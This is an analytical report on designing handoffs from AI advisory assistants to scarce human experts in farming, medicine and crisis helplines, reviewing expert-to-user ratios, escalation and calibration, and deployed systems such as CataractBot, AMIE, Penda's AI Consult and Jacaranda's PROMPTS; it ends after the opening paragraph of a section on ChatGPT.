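# Designing handoffs from AI advisors to scarce human experts in high-stakes domains

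## What a handoff is and how few experts there are

AI advisors, called assistants in this report, answer questions about health, emotional crises and farming, often for people who can't quickly reach a professional. Some cases need a human expert. A handoff is the process that takes such a case from the assistant to the expert and brings an answer back. The expert may be a doctor, a nurse, a counsellor or an extension officer (a public or NGO adviser to farmers).

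Suppose a maize farmer in Ghana finds caterpillars in the crop at dusk. Rain is due the next day, so the farmer wants to spray that evening and asks an advice app how much of the bottle to put into one knapsack sprayer. The only extension officer in the area serves more than a thousand farms and will not look at a phone until morning.

A pesticide mix that is too weak leaves the caterpillars alive, and one that is too strong can hurt the person spraying. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) puts wrong pesticide doses first among the harms that plausible but invented answers can cause on a farm. In a pilot in Ghana described in *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), officers made substantive changes to 19 AI-written recommendations, and 16 of those changes concerned the choice of pesticide or its dose.

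### Four actions and the parts of a handoff

The assistant can do four things with the farmer's question. It can answer with a dose. It can first ask which product the farmer has, how many litres the sprayer holds, and how tall the maize is. It can abstain (decline to answer). Or it can escalate (pass the case to the officer).

Officers themselves ask questions. In *Grounding AI in practice*, Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju report on focus groups they held in March 2025 with about 30 field officers from seven countries. The officers questioned and listened until they understood the problem behind a farmer's query, and even then they often had to decide on limited information. A question from the AI takes a minute of the farmer's time and none of the officer's, though it helps only if the farmer knows the answer.

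Abstention and escalation are easy to confuse because an assistant often does both at once. An assistant that only abstains leaves the farmer in the field with the bottle and no answer. If it also tells the farmer that the district agriculture office opens at eight, it makes a referral, which directs the user to an expert or service whether or not the assistant makes the connection.

A handoff has four steps: the assistant decides to escalate, information about the case goes to the officer, the officer replies, and the reply reaches the farmer. A failure at any step can undo the others. If the message to the officer reads only "question about dose", the officer has to phone the farmer to find out which product is in the bottle. If the reply arrives at nine in the morning and the farmer sprayed at seven, the handoff has failed, even though the assistant was right to escalate and the officer's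 answer was correct. Until an expert answers, the assistant gives the user interim advice on what to do, avoid and watch for.

### Two errors that share one queue

An assistant can make two kinds of error when it decides whether to escalate. In a missed escalation, which medicine calls under-triage, the assistant keeps a case that needs an expert, for example by guessing a dose for a product it cannot identify. In an unnecessary escalation, or over-triage, it passes on a case it could have handled, such as a question about a dose printed in the national pesticide register that it had open.

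When experts are plentiful, an unnecessary escalation wastes little more than a few minutes of someone's time. When they are scarce, it also delays other cases, because every case goes into the same queue. Suppose an officer can handle 20 cases a day (the expert capacity), and the assistant passes on 30, of which only 10 need an officer. The number of cases left waiting (the backlog) grows by 10 a day. After five days it reaches 50, and if the officer works in order of arrival, a farmer who joins the queue then waits two and a half days. This happens even though the assistant escalated every case that needed an officer. If it had kept the 20 easy cases, the officer would have answered the other 10 on the day they came in, with half the day to spare.

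An assistant that passes on fewer cases to shorten the queue will eventually hold back one that mattered. That error is worse than an unnecessary handoff. A suicidal caller who is missed may die, while a caller who only wanted an address takes up ten minutes of a counsellor's time.

### Confidence and calibration

An assistant needs to estimate its own chance of being right to choose between answering a case and escalating it. It escalates when the estimate falls below a set level, called the escalation threshold. The threshold is only as good as the estimate's calibration, which is how closely the assistant's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right.

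- An assistant gives 100 answers about doses, each with a stated confidence of 90%.
- If 90 of them are right it is well calibrated; if only 70 are right it is overconfident.

With a threshold of 80%, neither version would escalate any of the 100 cases. The first would let 10 wrong answers through and the second 30, and a reader couldn't tell the two apart from their stated confidence. An assistant can also be well calibrated and still know little. One that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it would send every case to the officer.

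A red flag is a sign that requires escalation to an expert, however confident the assistant is. For example, if the farmer asking about the dose for maize mentions that a child has drunk from the bottle, the assistant should escalate the case even if it is sure of the dose.

### Farmers per extension officer

The usual benchmark is one extension officer to 500 farmers. Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju say the real ratio in many countries is closer to one to 5,000, but give no method. Singh and colleagues, who work at the agricultural nonprofit Digital Green, write that there are more than 1,000 farmers per officer in many developing regions, citing an earlier publication. Both figures are more like order-of-magnitude estimates than measurements.

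Estimates of Ghana's ratio of extension officers to farmers depend on which officers and districts are counted. The agriculture minister, Eric Opoku, put it at one to about 1,500 in a 2025 speech, according to allAfrica's *Ghana: Agriculture Minister Decries Shortage of Extension Officer*. *Ghana FAP Country Profile 2022* (2023), from AGRA, an organisation that supports African smallholder farming, lists 2,000 active government officers and 400 from other bodies, and gives a ratio of one to 2,007. Without the 400, the ratio would be about one to 2,400. In the districts where AGRA runs programmes, it is one to 709.

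A third number comes from the Ghanaian pilot, where Li and colleagues asked 30 officers in an online questionnaire how many farmers they support in a crop season. The mean was 1,481, with a standard deviation of 2,780. Given those figures, at least one officer must have reported more than 6,500 farmers, so the typical officer may well serve far fewer than 1,481. Half of the 30 were district-level staff, who may have counted every farmer in the district.

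Nigerian figures are even less precise. Trust Radio's *1 extension worker for 6,466 farmers worrisome* reports an estimate from the country's 2025 national extension review meeting of one worker per 6,466 farm families, although its headline says farmers. AIT's *Lack Of Extension Services Stunts Agriculture Development, Food Security In Nigeria* (2026) gives one agent per 10,000 farmers. A family can include several farmers, which might explain part of the gap, but neither outlet explains its figure's counting method.

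These ratios are uncertain partly because nobody has settled whom to count. Davis, Gandhi and colleagues explain in *Agricultural Extension Services* that private companies, NGOs and farmers' organisations now give advice alongside the state, and they name monitoring performance as a major challenge for the field. The ratios are probably accurate to within a factor of two at best. But even the lower Ghanaian estimates leave each officer with well over the recommended 500.

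The shortage means farmers have to wait for advice. In the pilot's questionnaires, 70% of the officers said they usually took between 2 and 24 hours to give a pest recommendation. Of 36 farmers, 24 said that before the pilot they had bought sprays from a local shop without any advice.

### Doctors and nurses per head

Health workers are easier to count, and the figures are firmer. The largest recent estimate comes from *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026), which combines administrative records, household surveys and censuses from 204 countries and territories and fills the gaps with a statistical model. The study estimates that in 2023 sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people, or about one for every 3,400. High-income countries had 36.5, or one for every 274. The countries lowest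 on the study's development index had 3.8, with a wide uncertainty range of 2.9 to 5.8. The study puts the minimum for a moderate level of health coverage at 23.8.

Nurses are less scarce than doctors, though the gap between rich and poor countries is about as wide. Sub-Saharan Africa has 14.5 nurses per 10,000 people and the least developed countries have 9.9, compared with 121.8 in high-income countries. In some places, supply depends heavily on the type of expert. Ghana has 3.3 doctors and 40.8 nurses per 10,000 people, so a service there that passes cases to nurses instead of doctors draws on a pool about twelve times as large.

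In a separate count, the World Health Organization's *State of the world's nursing 2025* reports 37.1 nurses per 10,000 people worldwide, close to the GBD collaborators' 41.2. Down To Earth's *New WHO report warns of worsening global nursing shortage* gives a figure of 14.1 for WHO's African Region. These densities cover the whole workforce, most of which is busy on wards and in clinics. The number of doctors or nurses free to take cases from an assistant is much smaller and can't be determined from density figures.

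### Unanswered and delayed helpline contacts

Helplines log every contact, so their records show the shortage directly, in the number of people who wait or give up. The best recent data come from the United States, where anyone in suicidal crisis or distress can call, text or chat with the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 crisis centres. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a study by the auditing office of the US Congress, uses the network's records from July 2022 to September 2025, which the auditors checked for gaps and errors.

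| Contact | Share that counsellors answered, by month | Average wait, by month |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | about 83% at the start, about 90% at the end | 31 to 39 seconds |
| Texts | about 82% to about 100% | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes |
| Chats | about 70% to about 99% | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

Callers made about 460,000 calls in September 2025, so at an answer rate of 90%, roughly 46,000 went unanswered. Some of those callers changed their minds or lost the connection, and the records do not separate them from people who gave up waiting. The 90% figure is a national average, and state rates range from 57% to 100%.

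Texts and chats fared worst when demand jumped, as it did in the summer of 2024. Officials told GAO that longer conversations were a second reason for the dip in the summer of 2025, because a counsellor cannot take a new conversation until the current one ends. The officer's queue in the farming example works the same way.

Leaders of the centres blame staffing. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Holliday and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey answered by the leaders of 77% of centres. Of those leaders, 71% called their centre understaffed, and almost 90% had difficulty getting the resources to hire. These are self-reports from people with a reason to want bigger budgets, but state officials told GAO much the same.

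Shortages are not universal, even within one country. The Veterans Crisis Line, which had 1,149 staff in April 2026, answered between 89% and 99% of its contacts in each month of fiscal 2025 and picked up calls in 8.6 seconds on average, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026). The 988 network has received more than a billion dollars in federal awards since 2021, and helplines in poorer countries are unlikely to do better with less funding.

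### Checking every answer or only some

An expert can support an AI assistant in two broad ways, which take very different amounts of the expert's time. The expert can review every answer before the user sees it, or the assistant can answer most users itself and escalate selected cases to the expert.

The Ghanaian pilot took the first route for every newly written recommendation. Officers reviewed 135 of them during training sessions and left the substance of 116 unchanged. Those 116 checks were still useful, since nobody knew beforehand which 19 recommendations would need correcting, but they took officers' time. If an officer had 1,500 farmers who each asked one question a month, reviewing every answer would mean about 70 checks per working day, or nearly six hours at five minutes each. If the assistant instead escalated one question in ten, the officer would have seven cases a day. These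 would take 35 minutes at the same pace, though hard cases usually take longer.

Escalation saves that time because experts never read most of the assistant's answers, whereas under full review an officer at least looks at each one, however quickly. If the assistant fails to escalate a case that it should have, the mistake goes unnoticed until a crop fails, someone falls ill, or somebody checks the records.

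## How telemedicine services bring in a doctor

A medical service that combines AI with doctors has to decide when the doctors get involved. A doctor can check an answer after the patient has read it, or approve advice before it is sent. A clinician can treat the patient as usual while software looks for mistakes in the notes. Or a doctor can watch the whole conversation between the patient and the assistant, ready to stop it. Researchers have tried all four approaches with real patients or actors, and the amount of doctor time required varies widely.

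| Arrangement | Order of events | Doctor time |
|---|---|---|
| Check after sending | The assistant answers, the patient reads, the doctor confirms or corrects | A click per answer, and a minute or two more for a correction |
| Approve before sending | The assistant interviews the patient and drafts advice, the doctor edits and sends it | About 60% of a full text consultation |
| Warn the treating clinician | The clinician writes notes, the software flags a likely error, the clinician decides | No extra doctor; the clinician reads alerts during the visit |
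| Watch live | The assistant talks with the patient while a doctor looks on | The whole conversation, plus any appointment that follows |

Three of these systems assign a doctor to every case, so the assistant never has to decide whether to escalate. Only the software that warns a treating clinician has to choose when to do so.

### Checking answers after the patient has read them

CataractBot answers questions about cataract surgery over WhatsApp for patients of Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore and the relatives who look after them. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (*CataractBot*, 2024) designed it around doctors who often see about 50 patients and perform about 10 operations a day. A surgeon in the operating theatre can't look at a phone for hours, and patients who hear nothing turn to friends or the internet. So the assistant answers at once, and an expert checks the answer later.

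GPT-4 writes each answer from documents that hospital staff have put together. The patient gets the answer in about nine seconds, labeled as not yet verified. The operating doctor receives the question, the answer and a few details about the patient, and has to say whether the answer is accurate and complete. If the doctor clicks "Yes", the patient gets a confirmation. If the doctor clicks "No", the patient gets a message to wait for a correction. The doctor types a rough correction, and the assistant uses it to write a new answer. Questions about appointments or insurance go to a patient coordinator instead. If the first expert has not responded within three hours, the question also goes to a second expert, and after six hours both get a reminder.

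*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks of the service, during which 318 patients and relatives sent 1,992 messages. Five doctors and two coordinators checked the answers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are probably more dated than the findings about the experts' behaviour.

Experts took 160 minutes on average to verify an answer because they were busy with other work, even though the seven of them together received fewer than 11 answers a day. About 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones reached the three-hour limit and also went to a second expert.

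Checking the answers took little time. Experts who rejected an answer wrote the correction about 1.6 minutes later on average. If reading an answer and clicking takes half a minute (a guess, since the study gives no reading times), 100 answers would take roughly 80 minutes of expert time, including corrections.

Experts left only 1.26% of medical questions unverified, but 25.14% of logistical ones. Most of the unverified questions came in on the day before surgery, when patients and relatives repeatedly asked what time to arrive. The assistant had no access to the hospital's schedule, so it replied that it didn't know. Coordinators who looked up a time saved themselves no future work, because the answer applied to only one patient. For about one in eight of the unverified questions, an expert marked the answer wrong but never sent a correction, so patients knew not to trust the answer but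 didn't have the right one. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend connecting the assistant to the hospital's records so that experts no longer have to handle logistical questions.

Experts judged 65.60% of answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. Between those periods, a senior surgeon added the experts' corrections to the documents the assistant uses. "I don't know" replies fell by about eight percentage points, which could explain up to 40% of the improvement. The rest may come from better answers, easier questions, or experts clicking "Yes" more readily, but the logs don't show how much each contributed.

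The score also depends on which doctor is checking. The assistant first advised patients to wait 10 days after surgery before washing their hair. One doctor approved that answer and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the documents, so the assistant sometimes gave one and sometimes the other, and doctors kept correcting it to whatever they preferred.

In this arrangement, a patient may act on a wrong answer before a doctor checks it, which matters far more if the question is about chest pain than about coffee before surgery. Mo, an assistant from the telehealth company Alan, limits this risk by excluding high-risk conversations from the start and requiring a general practitioner to rate each reply within 15 minutes. The doctor can also edit a reply or take over the conversation. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett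 and colleagues (2025) point out that such a service can grow only as fast as its supply of doctors on duty. ASHABot, an assistant for community health workers in India, saves expert time by sending nurse-midwives only the questions it can't answer.

### Approving advice before the patient sees it

Vedadi and colleagues tested the opposite order. They adapted AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for interviewing patients and suggesting diagnoses, into a version called guardrailed AMIE that gives no personal medical advice. It asks about symptoms and history, and a second AI process screens every reply and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation. After the interview, the system writes a note for a doctor with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The doctor reads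 the note alongside the full transcript, makes any needed edits, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The doctor can do all this hours after the interview, so no doctor has to be on duty while patients are typing, but patients get no advice until the doctor has finished. The researchers' definition of personal advice includes referrals and any other step tailored to the patient's situation. Under a strict reading, the assistant could not send someone with chest pain to hospital, so a real service would need an exception for red-flag symptoms.

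Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases, presenting each case three times: once to the assistant, once to a doctor with only a few years of independent practice, and once to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to hold back their advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done each interview, and independent doctors graded the results.

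The reviewing doctors approved the assistant's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. They needed about 40% less time than doctors had spent on full text consultations in an earlier AMIE study. At that rate, a doctor with time for 10 text consultations could review 16 cases. The true saving may be smaller, because the two figures come from separate experiments and doctors don't usually consult by typing. Reviewing was also tiring, partly because the assistant's notes were much longer than human-written notes. In interviews afterwards, reviewers said they missed being able to contact the patient directly.

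A reviewing doctor who reads only the note can't know about a symptom that the interview missed. The case writers had listed ten red-flag symptoms to ask about in each case. The assistant covered 64% of them, and the two human groups covered 40% and 52%. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten, so a score below 100% isn't in itself a failure.

### Warning a clinician who is already with the patient

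Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult software reads the clinical officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes, but never communicates with patients. No case waits in a queue because the expert, the clinical officer, is already in the room.

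*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o reads everything entered so far each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but the clinician still makes the decision.

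Most of the design work went into deciding what should trigger a red alert. In early tests, the software raised one whenever part of the patient's history was missing. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed how the clinics work, and clinicians begin to ignore alerts when they see too many. Penda relaxed that rule and kept red alerts for missing vital signs, because clinicians can't safely choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. An older version required clinicians to press a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

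The first study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians at random, and outside doctors graded a sample of visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

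To achieve that gain, Penda had to persuade clinicians to act on the alerts. It tracked how often visits ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among those for whom the software ran invisibly. The rate fell substantially after Penda introduced coaching from colleagues and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers.

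*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial of whether patients did better with AI. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients who saw 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small one.

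The two results are compatible. The tool again improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans in the trial, but most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, which leaves few failures to prevent. The tool can still matter a lot in individual cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri credits it with helping her catch an infant's heart problem she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

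The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the AI cost four US cents per patient. This arrangement requires less extra clinician time than any other tested so far. But it only helps patients who have already reached a clinician, and people who write to an AI assistant often haven't.

### Watching the conversation live

The AMIE clinic study took the most cautious approach. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) let the assistant interview patients at a Boston clinic up to five days before an urgent appointment and suggest possible diagnoses to them. The Lancet published the study in October 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Google's parent company paid for the study.

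During every chat, a doctor watched the patient's screen over a video call. The doctor had instructions to step in if someone was at risk of harm, if the chat caused the patient serious distress, if the assistant's replies could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the same doctor talked with the patient and corrected any mistakes. A different clinician received a summary and transcript of the chat before seeing the patient at the appointment.

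One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them went on to the appointment. The doctors watching the chats never had to stop one, but they added or corrected something in three cases according to Brodeur and colleagues' preprint, and in as many as six according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which reports on the Lancet version. In one chat, the assistant described a past operation as upcoming.

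No stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but a true stop rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result by chance. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone who came about their mental health. None of the patients turned out to need emergency care, so the study didn't test whether the assistant would send such patients there. Screening at booking also missed two people who turned out during the chat to want help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for their visit.

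This arrangement takes the most doctor time. One doctor sits through the chat and the talk afterwards, and a second clinician still holds the full appointment. Brodeur and colleagues call it resource intensive and present it as a gold standard for safety. It makes sense for testing whether an assistant is safe enough for lighter supervision, but a service short of doctors could hardly run this way for long.

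Clinicians in the study also reported, in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which took time. Some clinicians also complained that transcripts arrived outside the hours they set aside for preparation, so they had to review the same patient twice. Clinicians who did read the transcript or summary found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits.

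### Whether triage removes work or moves it

Long before they had AI, health services hoped to save doctors' time by sorting patients. The ESTEEM trial, which Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues published in The Lancet in 2014, tested telephone triage at 42 general practices in England with nearly 21,000 patients. When a patient asked for a same-day appointment, the practice had a doctor call back first, had a nurse with decision software call back first, or handled the request as usual. The researchers counted each patient's contacts with primary care over the next 28 days.

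Triage increased the number of contacts and moved much of the work to the telephone. Patients averaged 1.91 contacts under usual care, 2.65 when a doctor called first and 2.81 when a nurse did. The cost was about £75 per patient in all three groups.

The triage call counts as one of those contacts. Excluding that call, patients whom a doctor called had about 1.65 contacts each, so a doctor's call added one contact and prevented, on average, only about a quarter of a later one. A nurse's call prevented about a tenth of a later contact.

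An AI assistant could save doctor time, because its interview takes none unless a doctor has to watch or repeat it. Guardrailed AMIE comes closest to this, since the doctor reads a note instead of interviewing the patient. In the Boston clinic, the study design required the chat to be in addition to the usual appointment.

An assistant may also prompt new questions. In the CataractBot pilot, patients and relatives said they felt less hesitant to ask the bot questions than to ask a doctor. That is good for patients, but someone has to check each extra answer. A service should therefore measure more than the minutes a doctor saves per case. It should also count contacts as ESTEEM did, over several weeks and across everyone the patient turned to.

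### Do doctors catch errors in a draft?

A doctor's review protects patients only if the doctor notices when the AI is wrong. Busy people who see one good draft after another may start to approve them without much thought. CataractBot's design could encourage this, because approving an answer takes one click, while rejecting it means typing a correction.

The experts there rejected 319 of 1,797 answers. Nearly half of those were "I don't know" replies, which anyone can spot, but more than 170 were actual answers. It is unknown how many wrong answers the experts approved. Finding out would require a second doctor to grade the same answers without seeing the first verdict.

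In the guardrailed AMIE test, which did have independent graders, the reviewing doctors edited a good deal, but their edits did not improve the quality of the diagnoses in 93.3% of cases and made it worse in 21.7%. Edits to the human interviewers' notes helped more often, in 17% to 20% of cases. Part of the gap arises because the assistant's diagnoses were better to begin with, so there was less to fix. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that the usual ways of grading medical notes don't suit AI-written ones.

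Some errors probably also got through. The assistant's first-choice diagnosis was wrong in about 11 of the 60 cases, and the reviewers held back only four messages. In many of the other cases with a wrong first choice, the right diagnosis was lower on the list, so the patient might still have had the right tests. The reviewers consistently corrected invented details, which they could check against the transcript. A wrong diagnosis is harder to catch that way because it can fit everything the patient said.

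The reviewers did not know who had written each note, and they approved messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the same rate as the AI's, 93.3%. These findings therefore don't show special deference to AI. The reviewers may trust any tidy draft from a colleague.

At Penda, by contrast, clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. An expert panel in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel found the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Even if all 195 cases of full compliance were unjustified, more than 500 of the 716 unjustified decisions would still have come from clinicians who ignored the advice or followed only part of it.

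The order of events may explain the difference. A reviewer who starts from a finished draft can approve it without further effort. A clinician who gets a red alert has already formed a view, perhaps explained it to the patient, and now has to take it back. In early testing, Penda found that clinicians were uncomfortable doing this, so it moved the alerts earlier in the visit. The settings differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this explanation, but it suggests that doctors tend to keep what has already been written.

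The Boston clinicians also read the assistant's list of diagnoses before they met the patient. Those who had read it reported in 57% of their surveys that the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some of the supervising doctors worried that colleagues would settle on the assistant's suggestions too early. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the changes were for the better.

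The direct way to measure over-reliance is to put drafts with known errors into the doctors' normal queue and count how many they approve. None of these four projects did that. A service that depends on doctors' review could run this test every month, using invented patients so that nobody is harmed.

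## How helplines pass callers to a person

A helpline has much less time to respond than a doctor reviewing drafts, who can usually leave one unread for a few hours. Callers who wait too long hang up, and the helpline may never find out what happened to them. Helplines have therefore developed ways to answer the most urgent callers first and to avoid losing people when one responder transfers them to another. An assistant that talks to people in crisis needs to do the same.

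### From greeting to follow-up

Someone who calls the 988 Lifeline hears a recorded greeting. The system then routes the call to a local centre, and the caller listens to music and wait messages until a counsellor picks up. In August 2023, the network began playing a new version of this audio to callers whose phone numbers were randomly chosen. The greeting was about 10 seconds shorter, the messages were reworded and the music was different. More of these callers reached a counsellor, according to the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences' *An updated caller experience resulted in more people being connected*. An AI assistant may lose people in the same way if it puts three paragraphs of sympathy above the phone number.

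The counsellor then judges how much danger the caller is in, and may keep talking, transfer the caller to another service or send emergency help. Text services can start assessing risk earlier, because people's first messages arrive before a counsellor is free. Some services also follow up to check whether the person got help.

### Warm transfers and phone numbers

A responder who needs to pass a caller on can give out another service's number. In a warm transfer, the responder instead calls that service and stays on the line until someone there answers.

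Organisations that want to make warm transfers to Britain's gambling helpline must make test calls first, according to GamCare's *Test transfers*. The organisations use these calls to check that callers get through without being cut off and that their own call recording stops after the transfer. Their staff also learn what waiting in the queue is like. In the United States, many warmlines (phone lines for people who want to talk before a problem becomes a crisis) can set up three-way calls, according to the *2021 National Warmline Survey Summary* (2024). Most warmlines prefer to bring in a regional crisis service rather than call 911 or send someone to an emergency room.

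If a service only gives out a number, the share of people who reach someone depends on how many call and how many of those calls are answered. Counsellors at 988 answer about 90% of calls, but the network's records don't include people who saw the number and never called. If half the people given the number called, about 45% would reach a counsellor, and if one in five called, about 18% would. A warm transfer removes the dialling step, though callers can still decline it and the other service may still be short of staff. Its main advantage is that the first responder notices when nobody answers and can try somewhere else.

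Recruitment for a COVID-19 trial offers a rough comparison from outside crisis work. Recruiters connected some respondents to a coordinator immediately and arranged to call others back. Those connected immediately were significantly more likely to enrol. The analysis was retrospective, so the people who were free to talk may also have been the keenest to join.

A chat assistant can copy part of a warm transfer. It can show a button that starts the call, keep the conversation open while the user waits, and ask whether anyone picked up.

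### Ranking the people who are waiting

Crisis Text Line, an American text service, answers people in order of risk. Software reads a texter's first few messages and moves anyone it labels "code orange" to the front of the queue. The service's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that, in a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, an updated version of the software was 90.2% accurate at identifying which texters were at imminent risk. The updated version raised 52% fewer false alarms than the first and had a 13% lower miss rate.

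These figures are several years old, and accuracy is a poor measure when few people are at high risk. If one texter in ten were at imminent risk, software that never flagged anyone would be right 90% of the time. The training data probably also lacks ratings for texters who gave up before a counsellor answered, because the service used ratings that counsellors gave after each conversation.

The ranking matters most when demand jumps. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes an evening in December 2017 when a viral post brought in a record number of texters, and a counsellor replied to one high-risk texter within 20 seconds. This is a single case, and the service chose it. The service's data chief told Caring Magazine that the software picked out more than 80% of texters with suicidal thoughts from their first three messages. Those it missed waited longer than they would have in an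 ordinary queue, because flagged texters moved ahead of them.

CMD-1, a detector that alerts clinical teams to crisis messages, had better reported results. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that CMD-1 flagged 97% of crisis messages and correctly left 97% of the others unflagged. Response times fell from over 10 hours to 10 minutes. Even so, most alerts can be false if crises are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages come from people in crisis. The detector would flag 97 of them and 297 others, so about one alert in four would be real.

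Three false alarms for each real crisis is acceptable if an alert only moves a message up the queue, but it would be far too many if each alert sent the police to someone's door. CMD-1's developers argue that clinicians should choose the cutoff for alerts.

### PROMPTS, a help desk for mothers in Kenya

PROMPTS, a free service from the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health, sends text messages to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions in English and Swahili. Jacaranda originally meant it to be one-way, but the staff accidentally set it up to accept replies and found out when mothers started texting back, as Alramamneh recounts in *Technology in support of maternity*. At first, a single agent answered up to 100 questions a day, according to AWS (2025), Jacaranda's cloud provider. The service now handles more than 15,000 a day, according to MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*.

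On a digital health platform for Kenyan women, software gives each message a topic and a priority, answers the routine ones and passes the rest to a desk staffed around the clock. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang et al., 2025) describes a version in which software answered roughly 86% of messages. AWS gives a figure of 70% for a later version. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, described an earlier design in which staff checked every suggested reply before it went out.

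In early 2025 the desk had 13 members, including nurses and nutritionists, and PROMPTS received between 4,000 and 15,000 messages a day. About 7% of cases involved a danger sign, such as bleeding or a baby moving less, and each of these leads to a phone call. If every message were a separate case, the desk would make between 280 and 1,050 calls a day. Even if all 13 members worked eight hours every day, the upper figure would mean 81 calls each, with less than six minutes per call.

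Vatsa and colleagues write that staff respond to high-priority messages within a minute. Penn State's *New AI tool helps provide better care to pregnant women in Kenya* says staff phone flagged mothers within an hour. Both can be true if a text comes before the call.

Jacaranda has changed its sorting software several times. Penn State researchers helped build the version it introduced in June 2022, which was about 17% more accurate than its predecessor at predicting high-risk conditions and cut the desk's workload by about 12%. *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* reports a weighted F1 score of 0.774 for this version. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of messages placed in a category that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the software found. Jacaranda has since moved to large language models and estimates that the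 program still makes errors in 30% of cases. Mothers who are unhappy with an answer get a human reply, but they may never complain about a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

Noora Health, a nonprofit whose platform in India receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month, first gave a language model a list of danger signs and used it to identify emergencies. The model had to interpret the message and make the clinical decision at the same time, and its reasoning didn't match the clinicians', according to *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026). In the replacement system, called TRACE, the model only extracts the symptoms, and written rules determine what is urgent.

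By Jacaranda's own count, 85% of the mothers PROMPTS flags go to hospital. Many of them might have gone anyway, since Alramamneh reports that most women with danger signs react in time on their own.

In a trial, Vatsa and colleagues recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities and offered PROMPTS at a randomly chosen half of them. The offer led to small gains, of 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, in knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care and the content of postnatal visits. Women offered PROMPTS also scored 3.6 percentage points higher on questions about danger signs in pregnancy. But the trial found no significant effect on whether women who had a danger sign sought care.

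That result is disappointing and matters most for a handoff, but it doesn't prove that the desk's calls are useless. The trial tested the whole platform, including 10 to 40 scheduled messages a month during pregnancy, and the desk can only help women who text in about a danger sign. The outcomes were also self-reported and date from 2021 and 2022, before the current software. PROMPTS costs about $2.50 per mother, according to Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health*, so even a modest benefit could justify the expense. The foundation, which funds Jacaranda, still wants stronger evidence that the service reduces deaths.

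### What ChatGPT does and what the law requires

ChatGPT shows local helplines to users who seem to be in crisis and may encourage them to contact emergency services, a professional or someone they trust. It refuses to give instructions for self-harm and shows crisis resources. In most cases, users have to contact the helpline or other service themselves.

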